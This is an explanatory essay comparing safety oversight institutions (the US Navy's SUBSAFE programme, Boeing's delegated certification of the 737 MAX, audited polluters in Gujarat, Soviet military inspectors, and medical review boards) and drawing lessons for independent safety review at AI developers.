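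Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this didn't delay the vessel. About 14% were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 might have been. Although this was a serious warning, the yard let the schedule limit its testing.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark on drawings every part that matters for these two purposes, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to all the marked parts.

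Three groups at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the design and upkeep of submarines, share the power to certify one.

| Group | What it controls | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programme managers | Cost, schedule and the choice between acceptable options | Waive a technical requirement |
| Technical authority | Requirements, waivers and which options are acceptable | Set the programme's budget or schedule |
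| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Audits and checks that the work complies | Change the requirements to let a submarine pass |

Suppose a shipyard receives a batch of valves made from slightly the wrong metal. The technical authority might allow the yard either to replace them or to keep them and limit the submarine's depth. The programme manager then picks the option that best suits the budget and schedule, but can't choose to install the valves and dive to full depth, however late the submarine is. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes this limit as a central part of the separation of powers. It lets the manager care about speed without controlling the safety margin.

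The Navy also requires positive approval for thousands of small jobs. Every step of the work has to leave objective quality evidence, which is a fact that one person observed, measured or tested and another can verify. For a weld, this could be the inspection reading and the signed form recording who did the job. An engineer's confidence doesn't count, and according to Leveson, neither does a calculated probability of failure, because nobody can check it in the same way. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy can't certify work that lacks this evidence, however skilled the people who did it. Even a perfect weld with a missing form holds up the submarine until somebody tests or redoes the weld.

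Auditors then check the work in two ways. In a certification audit, they examine one submarine by checking a sample of its records and installed equipment. In a functional audit, they examine whether an organisation's procedures can produce good work, and they watch people doing the job. The Navy audits its own headquarters as well as its contractors, and every yard has to audit itself.

Once the records are complete, the programme manager presents them to a certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of them can stop the certification over a problem until the problem is resolved. The submarine then goes on sea trials and must pass a second review before it can operate without restrictions. If a mechanic later opens a certified system, the crew or yard must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

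The three groups are only partly separate. For submarines coming out of major overhauls, the certifying official heads the directorate that contains both the safety office and the technical authority's representative. The groups' bosses all work for the Navy. SUBSAFE seems to rely less on separation than on giving each group a different job and requiring all of them to agree.

### What the loss record proves

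The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost only one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 people aboard. Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. But the cause is still disputed, and the Navy had postponed the full safety work on Scorpion. A critic could fairly count that postponement as a failure of the programme, since letting managers defer the work leaves some crews unprotected.

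The long average also makes the improvement look bigger than it was, because it includes the primitive submarines of the First World War era. Between 1946 and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate, it could have expected six or seven more losses by 2003, and the chance of having only one or none would have been about 1%. So the improvement was almost certainly real, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Of the three submarines, the Cochino was lost after a battery explosion and fire, and the Stickleback sank after a collision. Faulty pipes were not the main problem in either case. The Navy also replaced its older diesel submarines, and training and navigation improved.

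The Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began. Its fleet was smaller, so fewer losses were likely, but its record suggests that submarines were becoming safer for reasons besides SUBSAFE.

A collision in 2005 provides more direct evidence. The USS San Francisco, a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and many were hurt, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the submarine back to the surface. SUBSAFE exists to protect a submarine's ability to do both, although this one case can't show how an uncertified submarine would have fared.

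SUBSAFE also declined for a time, although no certified submarine sank during that period. Audits in the mid-1980s found discrepancies, and the Navy's chief engineer ordered a review by experienced submarine staff. They found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. A safety body can therefore get much worse without an accident to reveal it. The Navy noticed the decline only because it kept auditing when nothing seemed to be wrong.

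The Navy had audits and technical requirements for submarine safety from 1963, but its safety office became independent only in September 1985. The full three-way split of authority therefore can't explain why no certified submarine was lost in the first two decades.

### Which differences might matter

Leveson points to differences in how the two organisations handled exceptions. The Navy treats waivers as unusual and requires a technical specialist to justify them. At NASA, managers waived the O-ring constraint flight after flight and came to regard foam strikes as normal. This difference could matter a lot, because a safety body that holds requirements steady counters the drift that Vaughan described, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

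The Navy and NASA also treated missing evidence differently. Thresher's yard tested 5% of the suspect joints and let the submarine leave. Under SUBSAFE, the untested joints would have kept it in port. NASA's managers repeatedly let uncertainty count in favour of flying, with O-rings in 1986, foam in 2003 and thrusters in 2024. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said Starliner should have been "no-go" until engineers knew how to stop the failures from recurring, according to Gizmodo. Who has to prove their case looks more important than the exact reporting lines, since a well-separated body can still fail if it has to prove danger.

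Leveson also stresses that safety engineers need enough prestige for others to listen to them and enough knowledge to give sound advice. The Navy gives its technical authority to recognised experts and trains its people every year on past failures. Trainees listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and study the losses of Challenger and Thresher. But the Navy has had staffing problems too, as NASA has. It hired over 1,000 engineers after 1998, for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan still worried about having enough of them to oversee the work properly.

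None of this proves that the Navy's arrangement caused its better record. The organisations differed in many ways, and we can't separate the effects with only two cases. The shuttle was also much harder to make safe than a submarine, since it had to survive a rocket launch and re-entry at about 25 times the speed of sound. If the Navy had run the shuttle under SUBSAFE's rules, it might have lost fewer crews, or it might have decided that the shuttle could never meet them and stopped flying it.

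The comparison also has a selection problem, because people study NASA for its famous disasters and SUBSAFE for its famous success. There may be unstudied organisations with SUBSAFE's rules and a terrible record, or with NASA's rules and a good one. The evidence from within each organisation is somewhat better. The Navy did better after 1963 than before, and NASA's Starliner investigators could trace particular bad decisions to missing data and pressure. But many other things changed in these organisations at the same time.

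### Submarines and AI models

SUBSAFE also had an easier task than a similar programme at an AI developer would. Submarines of the same class share a design for decades, and engineers can inspect their parts. An AI developer replaces its models every few months, and nobody can identify the part of a neural network that would let it break into computers. This makes it hard to draw a boundary like SUBSAFE's around the parts critical to safety. It also complicates later changes, because further training could alter a model's behaviour almost anywhere, whereas replacing a valve leaves the rest of the hull unchanged.

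The Navy also largely agrees on what its submarines must do. They have to keep out water at a known pressure and return to the surface, and engineers can use physics to calculate how strong the pipes need to be. Even so, the Navy changed its safety criterion 37 times in the first eleven years before it settled on a manual. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model will misuse its access, or on how low the risk has to be. An AI safety body could require verifiable records from the start, such as proof that staff ran a test on the exact model awaiting release, but it would struggle to say which tests are enough to show that a model is safe.

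Finally, the Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines, and it operates them with its own sailors. If it refuses to certify one, the shipyard can't sell it to somebody else. The Navy bears the consequences of a delay and much of the harm from an accident, and its designers and senior managers routinely go on the sea trials. An AI developer has millions of customers and competitors who may release a similar model first, and its models could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Its safety body would need to withstand commercial pressure that SUBSAFE's officials have mostly not faced.

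## What happens when the builder employs or pays the inspector?

The US Navy employs the people who certify its submarines, so a shipyard can't cut their pay for finding a bad weld. Many other inspectors depend on the company they inspect, which either employs them or chooses and pays their firm. An AI developer that hires outsiders to test its model has the second arrangement. Evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from Boeing, whose own engineers sign approvals for the government, from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, and from Soviet factories, where the state stationed its own inspectors.

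### Boeing engineers who sign for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new American airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency lacks the staff to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees make some of the checks on its behalf. Regulators in other countries also use this system, called delegated certification. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

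Suppose a Boeing team designs a new flight control. The team has to show, with tests and calculations, that the control meets the FAA's rules. A Boeing employee acting as the FAA's delegate then decides whether it does. The FAA reviews some of the delegates' work and issues the certificate for the whole design.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA changed its oversight of delegates between 2005 and 2009. The FAA had previously appointed each delegate, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Boeing now appoints and manages about 1,500 delegates with little FAA involvement. Its managers and advisers also stand between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, because the agency wanted to spend less time answering delegates' questions.

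The FAA can remove a delegate who does the job badly, but it rarely does. In one case under the old system, it took more than three years from its first concerns about an engineer to decide not to renew his appointment. Boeing sets its delegates' pay and supervises their daily work, so they have more to fear from the company than from the agency. A former Boeing delegate told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The former delegate thought this check had disappeared.

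### What the delegates kept inside Boeing

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on readings from only one of two sensors. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

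Democratic staff of the House committee investigated for 18 months and found that Boeing's delegates knew about several problems that the FAA hadn't heard of. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. This should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots react. Several delegates knew of the test but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

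In 2016, another delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing looked into it, found "No real requirement violation", and made small adjustments. The FAA never heard about the concern. A year later, a delegate failed to tell the agency that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet.

Some of these delegates did raise concerns, but only with colleagues, who explained them away. They also asked whether the design broke a rule, rather than whether the FAA would want to know about their concerns. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly fail to report a worrying result because it falls outside the agreed tests.

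According to the House committee, a delegate approved a plan in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing disputes part of this account, replying that its team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the record of that decision, Boeing would use the name internally and describe the software externally as an addition.

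The FAA had meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first but later delegated those too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, and there were roughly 60 delegates for each engineer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency still had formal authority over the design but had lost much of its real authority.

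The House committee believes that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had fully understood MCAS. This is plausible but hard to prove. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had redesigned the software in 2016, because it affected tests they took part in, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. Senior FAA managers also sided with Boeing against the agency's experts over the MAX's rudder cables. Government inspectors could have made both mistakes even if there had been no delegates.

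Airlines in the United States also had a very good safety record under delegation. They flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and only one passenger died in an accident. The FAA made a similar argument after the committee published its findings, saying its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The record suggests that delegation can work for designs that engineers already understand well. It is much weaker evidence that delegation works for something new like MCAS, and AI developers mostly want approval for new things.

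### How many delegates felt pressure?

Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, while they were working on the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. The main result, according to the House committee's list of findings, was that 39% of delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure". In its detailed discussion, the committee instead wrote that 39% of respondents "perceived potential" undue pressure. This weaker version is probably safer to rely on because the discussion describes the survey more carefully.

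The survey also found that 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported such pressure. Even if none of them ever approved an unsafe part, Boeing and the FAA were less likely to hear from them. The two managers who had led the MAX programme knew about the survey but told investigators that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant issue.

The FAA had known for some time that delegates might favour Boeing. In a 2015 settlement of several enforcement cases, it made the company agree that the two most senior people in the delegates' unit would "not advocate" for Boeing. The company paid $12 million and could have owed another $24 million if it broke the terms. Its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations were more than $80 billion, so the penalty was too small to change much by itself.

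Pressure also reached inspectors whom Boeing did not employ. In an FAA survey of its own aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Across the whole safety organisation, 69% of respondents said they were comfortable reporting concerns. Still, inspectors paid by the government seem to have limited protection if their own bosses want to please the manufacturer.

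### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve any engineer a manufacturer newly selects as a delegate for design work, and delegates may talk to the agency directly. Supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work can face fines. The law also limits what the FAA may delegate on critical new features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Boeing had made mistaken assumptions of this kind about MCAS.

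The same law ordered an expert panel to study the safety culture of manufacturers that use delegates. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the delegates' management, which left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Although the law had changed who approved the delegates, Boeing still set their pay. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

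Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators concluded that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the required record of the job.

Delegated certification is hard to blame for this. Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate as well as a certified design. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so an FAA inspector presumably approved the Alaska Airlines plane. But the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been, and the paperwork didn't show that anyone had removed them. SUBSAFE, by contrast, requires a record and a new check whenever someone opens a certified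 system.

The FAA also took back the power to issue certificates for Boeing's 787 in 2022, after finding production defects. In September 2025, it returned some of this power for both aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production, which might have caught the missing bolts. The FAA could also compare the aircraft certified in Boeing's weeks with those certified in its own. If Boeing's had more defects, that would be some evidence that the inspector's employer matters.

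### An experiment with factory auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has produced better evidence of this kind. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. On paper, the rules are strict. An audit firm may serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report.

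Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors had apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements, probably because a factory that wants a clean report has little reason to pay for real measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around two large cities to the new rules. At these plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how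 closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges' repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors mostly invented numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

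| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

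The factories under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the limit is 30. However, the average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

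Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only slightly, which could easily be chance. Factories seem to have responded to the likely punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times a limit, but in under 10% of those against plants only slightly above one. Honest inspectors therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was ready to act on their reports. An AI evaluator would probably achieve much less if it reported to a chief executive who ignored its findings.

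### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't fully answer this, because each plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat readings at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fee without doing more careful work. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

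The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time. Reports were already more accurate in the first year, so the other new rules must have had some effect without the bonus.

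The repeat readings may also have mattered in their own right. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers secretly checked some plants under the ordinary system. Audit firms that had recently been checked at such plants became more accurate there, perhaps because they realised they could be checked anywhere. The evidence is tentative, but it fits the theory that inspectors behave better when their own misreporting can be detected.

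Random checks would be harder to use on AI developers because there are so few major models. If an auditor files ten false reports and a second team has a 20% chance of checking each one, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an evaluator who reviews only two models a year, the chance of being checked at least once would be 36%. The second team could instead repeat a fifth of the individual tests in every report, which would give it many more chances to find a false result. To do this, it would need access to the same version of the model and enough detail to run the tests the same way.

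The arrangement in Gujarat was fairly cheap, at an estimated $1,300 per plant, compared with benefits tentatively put at $7,300. But it lasted only two years, and the second set of inspectors might eventually have started colluding with the first. The auditors also measured fairly simple things, which a second team could check by putting a probe in the same chimney. Two teams judging whether an AI model would help an expert make a weapon may honestly disagree.

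### The army's inspectors in Soviet factories

Soviet planners separated jobs that a Western company would usually keep together. Research institutes studied new technologies, design bureaus turned them into designs, and factories made the products. This separation often worked badly, and it wasn't meant as a safety check. Each organisation had its own targets, so a factory manager who stopped production to introduce a better design could miss the output plan and lose a bonus. From the late 1960s, the government tried to fix this by merging many institutes, bureaus and factories into larger associations. An AI developer that split its researchers from its product teams might have the same delays and still lack a safety body.

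Every factory also had its own quality department, which was largely ineffective. Inspectors earned little pay or recognition, and managers had few reasons to let them hold up production. The armed forces cared more about quality because they had to use the weapons.

In the 1930s, the Soviet army and industry developed voenpriemka, or military acceptance. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka*, describe it as a way to contain fierce conflicts of interest between the two. The defence ministry placed its own agents in industry. According to *Quantity versus quality in the Soviet market for weapons*, they could check the quality of goods and reject any that fell short. Goods needed approval from inspectors who worked for the customer, so the system resembled the Navy's more than Boeing's.

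The Soviet military still didn't have full control. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, explain that a customer in a normal market can switch suppliers if the goods are bad, but the Soviet military often couldn't. The defence ministry tested goods before buying them, showed reluctance to buy, and used whatever political influence it had. Industry took countermeasures, and the ministry had to compromise because it needed the weapons. Rejecting even a defective batch of shells could leave the army without enough.

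Defects were also hard to prove. *Guns and Rubles* analyses cases in which the buyer can see that goods are defective but can't prove it to a third party. If the factory appeals to a senior official, the official hears two conflicting opinions, and accepting the factory's means more output. AI reviewers who rely on their impression of a model would have a similar problem in front of a board. The Navy requires evidence that a second person can verify, which protects its submarines and also helps its inspectors defend their findings.

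### Gorbachev's civilian inspectors

In January 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev extended the military's inspection system to civilian industry. Under state acceptance, or gospriemka, the state standards committee stationed inspectors at about 1,500 factories. The factories did not employ the inspectors or set their pay, and the inspectors could refuse goods that failed to meet the standards.

At first, the inspectors sent back large quantities of goods, and many factories fell behind their output plans. Workers then lost bonuses tied to those plans, often because of old machines or bad materials they couldn't control. At the KamAZ truck plant, workers protested about the effect on their pay even before the scheme officially began.

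The government wanted better goods but also needed more of them, and it had not given factories the means to produce both. An inspector at the end of the line could reject a machine made from poor steel but couldn't make the steelworks improve. Enforcement softened, and by about 1990 the government had largely abandoned the scheme. The inspectors were independent of the factories but not of the government, which was worried about shortages and angry workers.

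A count of rejected goods would be a poor way to judge either Soviet scheme, because it depends on both the quality of the goods and the strictness of the inspectors. If inspectors refuse only 2% of a factory's output, the factory might be excellent or the inspectors might be friendly. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring the auditors' accuracy separately from the factories' pollution. A safety body at an AI developer could do the same by having outsiders repeat its tests, since the number of models it has blocked is weak evidence of how well it works.

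### Employer or incentives?

The Gujarat audits are the best evidence that an inspector's employer isn't decisive. The auditors worked for the same private firms throughout, but they became much more honest when someone other than the plants they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. The Alaska Airlines case also supports this, since a government employee could not compensate for a missing record. In the Soviet Union, changing the inspectors' employer gave them real power to refuse goods, but that power weakened when refusals hurt the state too much.

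How inspectors are paid, assigned and checked probably matters more than who employs them, but an employer normally controls all three. The government gave Boeing's delegates approval powers, but Boeing set their salaries and managed their work. Having someone other than the builder employ the inspectors is the simplest way to change those incentives, though it may also cut inspectors off from the engineers who know most about the product.

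An AI developer could separate the inspector from the builder by extending Caputo's plan, which kept OpenAI's safety teams inside the company but protected their jobs and funding. Under the extended plan, an outside body would also set the evaluators' pay, decide which models they examine, and repeat some of their tests. None of the three cases tested this combination, and it would not address the friendships that worried Tirole. If the company used outside evaluators instead, it could pay into a fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Laws that require AI audits could also require this arrangement.

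Who employs the reviewer may matter more when the work depends on judgement. A second measurement can show that an auditor lied about dust levels, but nobody could easily have checked a Boeing delegate's opinion that pilots would react in time. If an opinion can't be checked, the reviewer can't be paid a bonus for accuracy, and their loyalties have more influence over the answer. The case for reviewers whose careers don't depend on the developer at all is therefore stronger for these decisions.

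Reviewers also need a clear duty to report, whoever employs them. Boeing's delegates kept the ten-second test to themselves partly because no rule required them to disclose it. A rule could require evaluators to send the safety body any result that might change its decision, even if the model has passed every required test. This would impose little burden and would not depend on resolving who should pay the evaluators.

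## What do review boards in medicine, biology and physics show?

An American university that wants to test a treatment on people usually needs permission from a committee made up largely of its own staff. The university gains money and prestige if the study goes ahead, but its officials can't overrule a refusal. In 1974, Congress made universities set up these committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), if they wanted federal health grants for research on people. It acted after the press revealed that government researchers at Tuskegee had left Black men with syphilis without penicillin.

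The boards get their power from a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Review by Institution*. Under it, officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The rule requires positive approval, so a study can't start while the board is still waiting for a document.

The boards are much weaker on separation. The university normally appoints the members, and a board needs only five. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no ties to the institution, but the non-scientist and the outsider can be the same person. Four of the five members can therefore be colleagues of the researchers they review. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflict of interest, but wanting the university to do well doesn't count as one.

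It is unclear how much outsiders contribute to review boards. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research in the United States* describes 28 non-scientists on National Institutes of Health (NIH) boards who felt their colleagues listened to them. But in studies of academic medical centres, outsiders and non-scientists said they felt ill prepared and not respected.

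A single member can still change a board's decision. In the trade article *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, a board member named Huston recalls a proposal that looked to her more like a way for the institution to make money than a research study. She spoke up just before the motion to approve it, and the board turned it down. Her story also suggests that the board would have approved the study if she had been absent.

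### One study, many verdicts

Reliable boards would usually reach the same verdict on the same study. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared the minutes of English ethics committees from three exercises in which different committees reviewed the same study. A committee can give a provisional verdict, which requires the researchers to make changes or answer questions before it decides.

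| Study | Committees | Verdicts | Average share of a committee's points that most committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |

The first two exercises probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the committees couldn't question the researchers as they normally would. In the third, the committees thought they were reviewing an ordinary application. All three that refused it objected to a plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Reasonable people can disagree about that, so the split doesn't show that any committee was careless. The herbal medicine study is more worrying, because the minutes did not make clear why some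 committees refused it while others only asked for changes.

American boards differ too. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one study at 14 hospitals and universities. Twelve boards approved it through a faster procedure and two discussed it at a full meeting. The boards took 14 days on average, while local researchers had taken 45 days to send in the forms. AI developers who complain about a slow safety body may sometimes cause more of the delay than the reviewers do.

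Boards also seem to focus on what is easiest to check. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of them they did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. Some members may have weighed these privately before the meeting. Still, judging risk leaves a board little to show for its effort, unlike correcting visible faults in a consent form. The pattern resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who neglects whatever the homeowner can't measure.

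### A fake device and three boards

In 2008, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented a medical device company and its product, a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a plan for human trials of the device to three commercial review boards. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

One board approved the trial by seven votes to none, after asking for simpler language in the consent form, and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check the claim in the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the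 other board wanted to see the results of the animal tests that the application mentioned.

The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Because no federal money or FDA-regulated product was involved, the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with any agency.

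Three boards are too few to estimate how often such reviews fail, and GAO had picked ones with light paperwork. All three were outside the company and depended on fees from the businesses they reviewed, yet two of them did the job well by asking, entirely by email, for the evidence behind the claims. The US Navy also asks for such evidence when it reviews submarine welds. None of the three boards questioned the fake medical licence, so even careful reviewers may assume that the applicant is honest.

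The test also shows why a developer shouldn't choose its own reviewer. Suppose that each board has a one in three chance of approving a dangerous study and that their errors are independent. A company that can try up to three boards until one approves the study would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). If all three had to approve it, the company would succeed about 4% of the time.

The board that approved the device was Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. It stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and then announced that it was closing, as Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. According to BioWorld, Coast protested that GAO had used fraud to trick it and said that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

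### The missing measure of success

Coast's defence is weaker than it sounds, even if it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad board approves one seriously harmful trial in every thousand it reviews, and a good board half as many. If each reviews 500 trials a year, then over four years the bad board will approve two harmful trials on average and the good board one. The bad board still has a 14% chance of a clean record over those four years, compared with 37% for the good board.

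Harm that a board prevents is hard to count because nobody observes it. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* gives this as one reason researchers know much more about the burdens of boards than about their benefits. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) gathered 43 studies of American boards, but GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still found no validated measure of how well a board protects people.

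Government inspectors check whether boards follow procedures, but they inspect few boards. The office responsible for federally funded research at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made about seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. More than 1,600 organisations ran boards reviewing research that the department supported, so at that rate each would be inspected about once every 230 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, but it later found that less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection were commercial or other independent boards, which reviewed about half of the research it regulates.

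GAO suggested several ways to measure whether boards work, including mock applications, audits of meetings by other boards, and surveys of trial participants. HHS consulted experts in 2023 and 2024. According to HHS's summary of one expert discussion, nobody yet knows how to judge a board's effectiveness or compare boards. By the end of 2025, HHS had adopted no new measure, but GAO counted its recommendation as implemented because the experts had met and discussed the options.

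A safety body at an AI developer could start with mock applications. Outsiders could occasionally give it a safety case with a serious planted flaw, such as results from an older version of the model, and record how often the members notice. This would test only for the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant. But after ten tests, the company would know more about how well its safety body catches flaws than HHS knows about most review boards.

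### Outsiders who see the results first

A review board mostly judges a plan. Once a large trial is under way, a second group, called a data monitoring committee, often reviews the data as they come in. The trial's sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, appoints outside doctors and statisticians to the committee. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that FDA rules require such a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. Sponsors of other large trials use them by choice.

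In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The sponsor's team normally doesn't know either. A separate statistician matches the results to the treatments and shows them to the committee in a closed session. The committee might learn that 30 people have died on the drug and 18 on the placebo, while the sponsor knows only that 48 people have died.

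This arrangement keeps the sponsor's hopes from biasing the trial. A company that saw a lucky early lead might want to stop the trial and declare success, and doctors who heard about it might steer their sickest patients towards the drug. The reviewers also know more than the people they restrain, whereas an internal safety body usually depends on the developers for its information.

### When is bad news bad enough?

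A committee that looks at trial data repeatedly can easily mistake chance for a real effect. Statisticians divide the gap between two groups by its typical random variation to get a number called z. If a drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time at any single look. A committee that looks five times and stops whenever z passes either limit will wrongly find an effect in about 14% of trials of such drugs.

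In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed that the committee demand very strong evidence early on and relax the standard as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the threshold at look k is about 2.04 × √(5/k), which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Stop if z is beyond | Chance of a gap this large at that look if the drug does nothing |
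|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

Suppose 62 people have died on the drug and 38 on the placebo, in groups of equal size. Then z is roughly (62 − 38)/√100, or 2.4. The committee would let the trial continue at the second look, but would have grounds to stop it at the fourth.

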